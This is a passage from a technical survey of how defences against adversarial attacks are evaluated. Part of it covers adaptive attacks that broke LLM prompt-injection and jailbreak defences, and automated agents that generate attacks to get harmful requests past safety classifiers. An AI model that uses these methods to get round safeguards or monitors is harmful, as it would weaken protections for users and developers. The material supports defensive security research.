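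None of the ten detectors withstood the fully informed attacker. Five gave no extra protection, three forced the attacker to alter pictures slightly more, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. One detector was picking up changes at the border of the picture, although it had seemed to reveal a basic difference between natural and adversarial digits. Border pixels in natural digits are almost always exactly zero. Standard attacks had changed them a little, but an attacker who knows this can leave them alone.

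Denying attackers access didn't protect the defences much either. For one defence, the partly informed attacker trained a copy on separate data and attacked the copy, and 98% of the resulting pictures also fooled the original.

The detector that was hardest to fool switches off parts of the network at random and rejects a picture if the network's answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They traced this failure to the scale of their loss function, replaced the function and succeeded 98% of the time. A team that stopped after the first attempt could truthfully have reported an adaptive test, but would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

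Any threat model for a detector includes attackers who don't know it exists, so the six early failures involved attackers who were within the threat model but untested. Informed attackers are harder to classify, because Carlini and Wagner did not sort the papers by whether they had ruled such attackers out. They do say that most of the papers followed none of their recommendations, one of which is to show that attackers who know about a detector cannot evade it.

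### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

The 2018 re-test comes closest to a complete survey. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and of these, six failed completely and one failed partly. The table shows four of them. One of the four includes adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

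| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under attack, according to its designers | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | recodes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | for example, rebuilds the picture from patches of clean pictures | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomisation | resizes and pads the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
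| PixelDefend | shifts the picture towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

All nine papers already included a fully informed attacker in their threat models, so adding that attacker to a list would have changed nothing. Some even described the right attack. The paper on the randomisation defence considered an attack over many random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging over those choices. PixelDefend also set aside an attack on the whole system, because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. The designers of these defences left the attacker untested because they misjudged what the attacker could do.

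Thermometer encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy against their own attack, which had full access to the model, but 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model. This was already a sign that their attack was weak. The re-test also found that thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was weaker than adversarial training alone, which keeps about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation limit. The designers had used their weak attack to generate the training examples, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

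The designers of the input transformations later tried to narrow their claim, telling Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about how it rebuilds images. That would exclude fully informed attackers, against whom the designers had not tested the defence, but the published claim was about an attacker with full access.

The two defences without masked gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy much below what their designers had claimed. One kept 47% accuracy, while the other kept about 15% against attacks that could change inputs by only half as much. Its own paper had reported a similar 16% after testing it against a strong attack.

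### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks, 2020

Designers responded to these results by running more adaptive tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had already been through an adaptive test, and found a stronger attack on every one.

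One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to make the slopes useless. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so a tiny change to the picture can make the output jump. The designers thought that the strongest attack without slopes was to build adversarial examples on a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the slopes at 20,000 random points around each picture. This reduced the accuracy of the version with adversarial training from the claimed 50% to 0.16%.

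In another case, the designers tested their defence carefully but missed a stronger attack. The defence adds one detector per label, and if the classifier answers "cat", the cat detector has to agree. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that the designers "seemed to have done everything right" and that the defence would survive. Then they noticed that the designers' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels, although an attacker only has to fool the one that matches the classifier's answer. Trying to fool the others used up the small changes the attacker was allowed to make. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong label at a time and targeted only its detector, which cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

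In several other papers, the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers. Every defence had claimed robustness to a fully informed attacker, but this attacker had again gone untested, because the designers had not made good use of what their simulated attacker knew about the defence.

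Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so "thirteen out of thirteen" is not a failure rate for the whole field. However, they fixed the list before they knew the results. Their attacks did not reduce every model to zero accuracy. The teams behind twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate.

### Twelve defences for language models, 2025

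Researchers working on language models faced the same problem, but the attack methods used on images were harder to apply. Text comes in separate tokens, so an attacker can't change a word slightly by following a gradient. Designers often tested their defences against fixed collections of old attacks instead. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

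They re-tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes some texts, scores the target's responses, keeps what worked best and proposes variations. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, researchers train the attacking model itself on the scores. For each defence they chose the method that seemed most likely to work. Some of the results:

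| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
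| MELON | runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences in the table and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The original papers for most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

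Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

MELON is the only one of these cases where knowledge of the defence made a measured difference. It runs the model a second time with a hidden request and flags an injection if the model takes the same action both times. Nasr and colleagues write that this "implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing" the request. Because the reliance is unstated, the threat model omits attackers who know the request. Stating it would have explicitly excluded them, but the defence would still have failed against an attacker without that knowledge, who succeeded 76% of the time.

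Most of the other defences had originally been tested against a fixed set of attacks, whereas the new experiments adapted the attacks to each defence. Designers who stated that the attacker knew their defence, but still ran the same fixed attacks, would have reported the same low attack success rates. Earlier in the year, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) had similarly reported that eight defences for AI agents all failed against attacks designed for each one.

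Carlini is an author of all four re-tests from 2017 to 2025, so they are not independent of one another. The designers' confirmations in 2020 and work by other groups reduce this worry. One of those groups separately published a very similar attack on one of the thirteen defences.

### Two cases from 2026

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined an image defence that gives every real label a "dummy" twin. Training steers adversarial pictures of a cat towards "dummy cat", and the system then reports "dummy cat" as "cat". With $K$ real labels, $z_y$ as the score of the correct one and $z_{y+K}$ as the score of its twin, the attacker needs

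$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i > \max(z_y,\ z_{y+K})$$

AutoAttack, the standard set of automated attacks on image classifiers, only tries to push another label's score above the correct label's score, $z_y$. The twin's score is the easiest to raise, but raising it doesn't cause a misclassification. The defence kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Yu and colleagues attacked the correct label and its twin together, accuracy fell to 29.52%. The attacker had full access to the model in both tests, and the difference in accuracy came from what counted as a successful attack.

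In the other case, the designers re-tested their own defence. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) adds three layers of protection to systems that look up documents before they answer. The attacker plants false documents for the system to find. One layer screens new documents, another ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and the last compares answers from three different language models. Together, the layers cut a published attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then changed only the format of the false documents. All 500 passed the screening layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% on a system with no defence.

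The layers failed together because the later ones use the same retrieved documents. Once false documents dominate, three models that read them will give the same wrong answer. Agreement reached 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, while almost 99% of attacks succeeded.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the full defence does no better than none, but their figures can be read as showing a small benefit. Against an undefended system, an attacker would use the original documents, which succeed 79% of the time, so having to disguise them puts the attacker at some disadvantage. This benefit is far smaller than the drop to 1% suggested.

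### AI systems that build the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argued that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so no fixed tool can test every defence. AutoAttack's failure to handle the dummy labels supports their argument. An AI agent that reads a new defence and writes an attack for it is not a fixed tool, however, so the argument may not apply to it.

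*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break 75 published defences of image classifiers. The best agent broke 18 of the 24 defences whose code was written like a homework exercise, but only 9 of the 51 that used the researchers' original code. Those figures date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described an agent that writes new algorithms for attacking language models. The agent starts with more than 30 published methods, writes a variation, tests it within a fixed computing budget and uses the result to plan the next one. Its best algorithm got up to 80% of 40 harmful requests past an OpenAI model that screens for them, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. Another forced a version of MetaSecAlign to give a chosen reply in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. The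 agent had developed that algorithm on unrelated models, so it was a stronger general attack, not one adapted to the defence.

Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the same agent did far worse without the library of earlier attacks. *Claudini* proposes automated searches of this kind as the minimum standard for testing a defence. They would catch designers who test their defence only by running an old attack algorithm unchanged, a common failing among the re-tested defences.

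*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically for prompt injection attacks, alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders for resisting it and finishing their task. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from a contest held in late 2025, it found more working attacks than the human contestants had. In the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than the automated search, though the two comparisons used different scenarios.

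OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which was then its most robust model against prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". A model trained against one attacker also needs testing against others, for the reason Tramèr and colleagues gave.

GPT-Red works within a threat model that people wrote for it. It may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unprotected files, but not the user's instruction file. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules. GPT-Red therefore will not show what someone with access to the instruction file could do, however good it becomes at writing malicious search results.

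### Whether any defence could pass

Designers might object that these experiments set an impossible standard, since every defence fails if attackers can spend unlimited effort on it.

The attackers in the re-tests had plenty of computing power but were limited in other ways. On images, they stayed within the designers' limits on how much an image could be changed, and some forms of adversarial training still preserved part of a model's accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also argue that limiting an attacker's computation means little when the attack needs so little of it. A model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can perform, but many attackers could run a cluster of graphics processors for a day.

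The objection has more force against the human contest. Suppose each participant has only a 1% chance of breaking a defence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

A perfect collective score therefore shows that an attack exists, but gives little indication of how hard it is for one person to find. That difficulty matters less once somebody publishes the attack. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how much effort each defence demands, and they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A designer who only wants to make attacks harder can claim to have done so if the threat model states the attacker's budget and the tests use all of it.

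Some guarantees hold however hard an attacker tries. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, describes a system in which ordinary code, outside the language model, decides which operation to run and whether to allow any outside action. The code bases these decisions only on where an input came from, not on its content. Shkolnikov proved that no untrusted input can trigger an outside action, by checking all 8,729 configurations of a small version of the system and showing that the result extends to larger ones. None of 12 attempts by adaptive attackers triggered one.

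The proof doesn't cover the text that the model writes, where the system resisted 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. Each type of adaptive attacker had 30 scenarios, so the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The attacking model had only ten attempts per scenario, and a more persistent attacker might do better. The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the operator, the code or the program that labels each input with its source. Shkolnikov states these exclusions, and anyone who relies on the guarantee has to protect those parts by other means.

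## Experiments with attackers in another role or with another goal

In the re-tests of image and language-model defences, the new attackers mostly used better methods than the ones the designers had tried, but had the same role and goal. Researchers who study privacy and model theft have also changed the attacker's role or goal. They have tested a server that cheats its users, an accuser who lies about a theft, a privacy attacker who doesn't need the information a defence hides, and another who cares more about one unusual person than about the average.

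Each of these attackers can be found by asking a question in the eight-step procedure. As with the forged watermark, the right questions are easy to pick in hindsight, so this shows only that a review could have found the attackers, not how often a real review would have.

### A server that sends its users different models

Suppose a company uses federated learning to train a model that predicts the next word someone will type, while the messages stay on the users' phones. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to a group of phones. Each phone computes how the parameters should change to fit its owner's messages and sends that change back as an update. The server averages the updates and applies the result.

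An update can reveal the data behind it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, pointed out that common networks have at least one parameter per word that a phone's update changes only if its owner has typed that word. They proposed secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates without showing it any single one. Each pair of users agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to their update and the other subtracts. If $x_u$ is the update of user $u$, and $s_{u,v}$ is the mask for the pair $u<v$, then user $u$ sends

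$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u}$$

Each $y_u$ looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds all the $y_u$ together. Much of the rest of the protocol deals with phones that lose their connection halfway, because their masks would otherwise stay in the sum.

The 2016 paper considers a server that follows the rules but studies everything it receives, one that lies about which phones have dropped out, and one that can also read the memory of some phones. It excludes "arbitrarily malicious servers", which a footnote defers to a fuller version.

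The fuller version, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), includes them. Its main theorem covers a server that can send any message and work with some of the users. Let $n$ be the number of users, $n_C$ the number who help the server, and $t$ the minimum number who must stay to the end. If $2t > n + n_C$, the server learns nothing about the honest users' updates except a sum that includes at least $t - n_C$ of them. With 1,000 users and no accomplices, $t = 501$ is enough, and the sum includes at least 501 users' updates. The theorem assumes that a trusted party vouches for the users' keys, since the server could otherwise group one real user with invented ones. It guarantees only that inputs stay private, so a dishonest user can still spoil the result.

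In the same paper, Bonawitz and colleagues also made the broader claim that in federated learning, secure aggregation would let the server learn that somebody in the group had typed a given word, but not who. This claim depends on how the phones compute their updates, which the theorem takes as given.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, kept exactly the threat model of the 2017 theorem and attacked the broader claim. Their server sends the real model to one target and a "dead" model to everyone else. Many networks are built from units that output $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias. If the server sets the weights to zero and the bias to a negative number, the unit outputs zero whatever the input. Small changes to its parameters then make no difference, so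 the phone's update for them is zero as well. When the server adds up the updates, it gets

$$0 + \dots + 0 + x_{\text{target}} + 0 + \dots + 0 = x_{\text{target}}$$

In the example with 1,000 users, the sum still includes at least 501 updates, as the theorem guarantees, but all except one are zero. For the typing model, the server could then learn which words one person had used. The attack works with any number of users and against any secure-aggregation protocol. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that reveals only the sum, and the attack still succeeded.

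A phone can easily detect that its whole update is zero, so they also designed a stealthier attack. The server picks two parameters, less than a thousandth of a percent of the network, and makes only those two dead in the copies it sends to the other users. It trains the target's copy so that the same two parameters react to one particular picture. If the users' summed update for those parameters isn't zero, the target probably has that picture. In tests on three collections of images, the attack never missed a picture that was there. It was right about 99% of the time when the target trained on up to 128 pictures at once, and more than 96% of the time in the worst configuration. The errors came from pictures that resembled the one the server was looking for.

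Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, studied how much a cheating server can extract from a single update when there is no secure aggregation. Take one unit in the first layer of a network, with weights $W_i$ and bias $b_i$. If the unit responds to only one picture $x$ in the batch, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\, x$$

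Both slopes are in the update, so the server can divide one by the other to recover the picture exactly. If several pictures set off the same unit, their contributions add up and the division gives a blend. An honest but curious server therefore recovers only some of the pictures. Boenisch and colleagues had the server choose "trap weights" that make each unit likely to respond to just one item per batch. From batches of 100, it perfectly recovered more than half of the photographs in one test and more than 65% of the film reviews in another. The server needed a small sample of similar data to choose these weights. Boenisch and colleagues expect that a server could also send trap weights to a single target as part of Pasquini and colleagues' attack, to get around secure aggregation.

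The 2017 paper makes two claims, and only one of them leaves out an attacker. The theorem covers a malicious server, and none of the work discussed here refutes the theorem. The claim about who typed a word leaves out a server that tampers with the model, because the paper's security analysis covers only messages inside the aggregation protocol. Pasquini and colleagues similarly observe that the proofs cover only the protocol, not federated learning as a whole.

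Step 2 of the procedure, drawing a diagram of the whole system in which the defence will run, would have helped. A diagram of the aggregation protocol alone shows the phones sending updates to the server. A diagram of the full system also shows the server sending parameters to the phones. STRIDE's question about tampering then applies to those parameters, and the server is the obvious candidate for the attacker.

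Pasquini and colleagues discuss several repairs. Phones could drop out of the protocol when their whole update is zero, which stops the first attack but not the second. Users could exchange signed summaries of the parameters they received, though this adds another round of messages. The neatest repair adds no extra round and computes each mask from both the pair's shared secret and the parameters, so that the masks cancel only if both users have the same model. A server can still send the same harmful model to everyone, and under secure aggregation it would then learn that somebody has a certain picture, but not who.

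A 2025 survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still listed inconsistent models among the threats and recommended checking that all users receive the same model. The weaker attacker also still appears in teaching. TU Berlin's undated course text *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation* presents a server that follows the protocol as the standard formulation of Bonawitz and colleagues, although their 2017 theorem allows for a server that does not follow it.

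### An accuser who lies about a stolen model

A company that suspects a rival of copying its model needs a way to prove it. In a typical scheme, the owner prepares a trigger set, a collection of perhaps 100 pictures with wrong labels that only the owner's model and copies of it should give. A watermark puts this behaviour into the model during training, while a fingerprint uses odd behaviour that the finished model already has. In a dispute, a judge runs the suspect's model $F$ on the trigger set and calculates the share of pictures that get the owner's wrong label:

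$$\text{score}(F) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : F(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } y_i \text{ is wrong}\,\}$$

If the score is above a threshold, the judge concludes that the suspect's model derives from the owner's.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, surveyed 16 schemes for resolving who owns a model. Most of the designers had concentrated on thieves who try to hide a theft, for instance by retraining the stolen model until its identifying mark fades. Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who wants to win a case against someone who stole nothing. Like an attacker who forges text watermarks, this accuser wants the test to give a false positive.

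The attack uses the fact that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one model also fools others trained for the same task. The accuser trains their own model, alters pictures until it mislabels them, and submits these as the trigger set. Innocent models then tend to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues deliberately made the attack difficult. Their accuser has data similar to the victim's, but must register the trigger set with a timestamp before the victim's model exists, and so cannot query the model or know its design. Most of the schemes don't explicitly require timestamps, and without them the accuser could tailor the pictures to the victim's model.

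They attacked six schemes. The table gives results for small photographs of ten kinds of object, when the accuser's and the victim's models differed in design and training pictures. The judge sets the ordinary threshold at the average score of some innocent models and some copies, and the strict threshold at the lowest score of any copy.

| Scheme | What the accuser presents | Ordinary threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
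|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | unrelated pictures with random wrong labels | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | a watermark entangled with the ordinary training data | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Blind watermark | marked pictures that look like ordinary ones | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | wrong answers given to a few customers' queries | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Lukas and colleagues | adversarial examples that should fool only copies | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
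| Dataset inference | signs that a model learned from the owner's data | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 |

The last row uses a different measure, on a scale that also ends at 100. The false claims beat the ordinary threshold in all six schemes. Liu and colleagues write that they also beat the strict threshold in every scheme except the blind watermark, but by their own figures the claims fail against DAWN at that threshold too. The drawback of a strict threshold is that a thief can score below it by changing the stolen model a little. Dataset inference has trouble even when the accuser is honest, since innocent models scored as high as 90, well above the 72.8 of a real copy.

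Liu and colleagues also made a false claim against the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, without knowing anything about its design or training data. Amazon's model gave the accuser's wrong label to about 68% of the trigger pictures. This was above the strict threshold for every scheme that uses this score, though that threshold was 59% for one scheme and 2% for another. Preparing a trigger set took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train a few practice models. In the test with small photographs, an accuser's model with only 75% accuracy was enough to claim a victim's model with 86% accuracy under the ordinary thresholds.

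According to Liu and colleagues, most of the schemes did not consider this accuser. Earlier researchers had worried about people who add a second watermark to an existing model, and timestamps settle those disputes. The blind watermark's designers, by contrast, did consider an accuser who tries to fake a trigger set, but claimed that nobody could do so without their secret encoding program. They had not considered transferable adversarial examples, so their threat model included this attacker, but they had not tested against it.

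In step 4, the reviewer lists who could act at each element of the diagram and what they would gain. Only the accuser, the suspect and the judge take part in an ownership dispute, so the list is short. The reviewer can also start from the verdict and consider who benefits if it is wrong. A wrongful acquittal benefits a thief, while a wrongful conviction benefits the accuser, who also supplies the evidence.

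The fixes shift some of the work to the judge. The judge could train several innocent models and reject any trigger set that would mark them all as stolen. An accuser who can bring many cases might learn to get around those models, so the judge would have to limit the number of disputes or charge for them. The judge could also generate the trigger set, although this doesn't work for DAWN or dataset inference. Potential victims could protect themselves by training on adversarial examples. This reduced the innocent model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training take 3 to 30 times as long. A score of 32.5% would still exceed the threshold for the scheme by Adi and colleagues if the judge kept it at the usual 29%.

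Two years later, *FIT-Print* (2025) reported successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods. After the attack, innocent models looked about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more so. The paper also proposes a fingerprint designed to resist such claims. Liu and colleagues left for later work the question of whether an accuser could succeed without data similar to the victim's. If not, models trained on rare or private data may be safer.

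### A snoop who needs only the label

Membership inference aims to find out whether a record was in a model's training data. Most attempts have relied on the confidence scores that a model returns with its answer, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The simple defence is to hide or blur the scores. *OSLO* (2024) observes that a service can easily stop attacks that need scores by returning only the label.

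That is correct, but the label itself gives something away. The crudest attack is to guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on its training data and $b$ its accuracy on new data. If half of the records in a test come from each group, the guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\, a + \tfrac12\,(1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(a-b)$$

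For a model that gets 100% of its training data right and 80% of new data, this is 60%. A defence that alters only the scores does not change $a$ or $b$, so it has no effect on this attack.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues developed much better attacks of this kind in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020). Instead of using the missing score, the attacker alters the record, asks for the label again, and measures how large a change it takes to flip the label. Training examples usually withstand larger changes, for the same reason that they get higher scores. One version of the attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Another needs fewer queries. It tries a few standard alterations, such as shifting the picture slightly, and checks whether the label stays the same.

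On images, the search for the smallest change did at least as well as the score-based attack. The version that needed fewer queries beat the crude guess but not the score-based attack, and a combination of the two label-only attacks beat all the others. For other kinds of data, Choquette-Choo and colleagues added random noise to the records. With 10,000 queries, their attacks came within 4 percentage points of those that used scores. All the attacks became weaker as the training set grew, because the gap between $a$ and $b$ shrank.

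The defences that blur scores stopped algorithms that read the scores, but they never stopped an attacker who could see the scores, because that attacker could ignore them and use only the label. This result is therefore consistent with the covering argument, in which an attacker who sees the scores covers one who sees only the label. A designer who claims that such a defence protects against anyone who can query the model has left the label-only attacker untested. The designer could exclude this attacker by claiming protection only against score-based attacks, but that would be of little use to the people in the training data, since an attacker doesn't have to use the scores.

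A reviewer using STRIDE would identify this attacker by asking what information the system discloses with the defence in place. The system still returns a label for each query, so the reviewer would then ask what somebody could work out from thousands of labels, and how many queries they would have the patience and money to make.

*OSLO* notes that earlier label-only attacks typically need many queries, and proposes one that needs only a single query, so a limit on queries cannot prevent it. It also notes that the earlier attacks find few members if the attacker can tolerate only a few false alarms. Attackers who want to be sure that a particular person is a member would care more about this than about the average success rate.

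### The most exposed person in the training data

Average accuracy can make a serious leak look negligible. Suppose an attacker can tell with certainty whether 2 people in 100 were in the training data and guesses at random for the other 98. The attacker is right $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 51\%$ of the time. A paper that reports only this figure will make the model seem to leak almost nothing, although those two people have no protection. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) summarises an earlier critique by Carlini and colleagues, who proposed measuring how many members of the training set an attacker finds while raising very few false alarms.

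Even this measure can mislead if researchers average it over everybody. Imagine 10,000 people in a training set, 10 of whom have very unusual records. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker finds each of the 10 with a probability of 90% but does no better than chance with the rest, finding 0.1% of them. The average is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + 9{,}990 \times 0.001}{10{,}000} \approx 0.19\%$$

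The defence looks excellent on average, but it does not protect the ten. The average matters to an attacker who wants a long list of members, perhaps to sell it, but not to one who is curious about a single patient with a rare disease, whose record is likely to be among the unusual ones.

Aerni and colleagues re-tested empirical defences from this point of view in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). The designers of such defences offer test results instead of a mathematical guarantee and hope to keep more of the model's accuracy in return. The original evaluations had not properly measured the leak for the most vulnerable records. Many had also used outdated attacks or had failed to adapt the attack to the defence, a problem that re-tests of image classifiers had exposed too. Aerni and colleagues found much larger leaks and a completely different ranking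 of the defences. According to the Forgotten-by-Design report, the earlier underestimates reached orders of magnitude. Part of that gap is probably due to stronger attacks rather than the choice of records.

They also compared the defences with DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise. It provides differential privacy, a guarantee that applies to every record, however unusual. Apart from a very small extra probability, an attacker's chance of correctly identifying a member is at most

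$$e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{(false-alarm rate)}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, nobody can find a given member more than about 0.27% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula gives nearly 300%, which is no guarantee at all, since a probability can't exceed 100%.

Designers of empirical defences had often left DP-SGD out of their comparisons. Aerni and colleagues tuned it for accuracy, which weakens its formal guarantee. It still gave better privacy than every empirical defence they tested, at similar accuracy. Because the guarantee is so weak, the evidence for this result is experimental, as it is for the other defences. A better attack could find larger leaks in the DP-SGD models too, up to the limit set by their $\varepsilon$.

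If a paper claims to protect the people in the training data, its threat model includes an attacker who targets the most exposed of them. The experiments didn't represent that attacker, so the defence wasn't tested against one. A claim only to reduce the average leak would have excluded this attacker, and a hospital that read the claim carefully might then have looked for another defence.

STRIDE would not help much here, because membership inference is already on the list as a form of information disclosure. The first and last steps of the procedure are more useful. In step 1, the authors must state a claim precise enough to refute, so they have to decide whether "protects privacy" means everyone's privacy or the average person's. In step 8, they must define success for each attacker, and an attacker who is after one patient needs only a single confident answer.

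The Forgotten-by-Design report, published the following year, adopts both conclusions. It recommends that evaluations focus on vulnerable records, and describes differential privacy as a reasonable defence when developers tune it for a practical balance between privacy and accuracy.

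## Experiments with attackers who wait or use the system around the model

Some attackers may succeed just by waiting until better technology makes an old defence useless. Others exploit a part of the system that its designers did not analyse, such as a data filter, a list of web addresses or an option that a company offers its customers. Researchers have tested such attacks on cloaked pictures, privacy guarantees, web-scale training sets and protections against copying a language model.

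### Cloaked photographs

*Fawkes* (2020) presented a tool for people who don't want companies to train face-recognition systems on the photographs they post online. Before posting a picture, the owner uses the tool to add a "cloak", a set of pixel changes too small to notice. A recognition model trained on cloaked pictures learns the wrong features for that person, and should fail to recognise them in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera. The paper claims this works against any model trained on the pictures, and reports 100% success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

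Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, considered a company that keeps the pictures and waits for a better training method. (They call the person with the cloak the attacker, because cloaks poison training data, but the company is the one breaching someone's privacy.) Once the company has copied a picture, its owner can't change the cloak. If someone later invents a training method that resists the cloaks of 2020, the company can train on its pictures from 2020 and ignore newer ones, since faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race, because a better cloak in 2021 doesn't protect pictures the company already has.

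Researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they simulated one celebrity cloaking every picture they posted. An older recognition model then misidentified 55% to 77% of that person's uncloaked pictures, compared with 8% for people who didn't use cloaks. The protection disappeared when the researchers tuned the model on cloaked pictures of other people, which anyone can make with the public tools.

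A company that didn't know about cloaks could do as well by switching models. The April 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate in the model it targeted, but it failed against a newer model called MagFace and a recognition model built on OpenAI's CLIP. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the CLIP model.

These results are weaker evidence for waiting than they seem. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the new Fawkes, and CLIP came out in January 2021, the same month as LowKey. The company needed a model the designers hadn't targeted, but not necessarily a later one. A separate experiment with ordinary image classifiers tested the effect of time more directly. Adversarial examples made with the best models of 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

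Upgrading the tool didn't help people who had already posted pictures. When half of a person's pictures had the original cloak and half had the new one, the model that the new cloak targeted had an error rate of only 6%. Even one uncloaked picture weakened the protection considerably. The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity pictures with one cloaked person at a time, which may have made recognition easier. On the other hand, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues counted only the model's first guess, while police might accept a list of 50 candidates.

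They call the belief that cloaks will also work on future models an "unwritten assumption". By their account, this assumption leaves out the company that waits for a newer model. They see legislation as the only remedy, but researchers have continued to design cloaks. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) tests a new cloak against six existing recognition models. *AuraMask* (2026) compares its filters with Fawkes and LowKey on models including FaceNet (2015) and ArcFace (2018). Good results in such tests can't show how long a posted picture will stay protected.

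### Cloaked artworks

*Glaze* (2023) applied a similar idea to art. A forger can imitate a living artist by further training an image generator on a few of the artist's works. Glaze alters the works so that the generator learns a different style. The artists surveyed for the paper found that it disrupted imitation.

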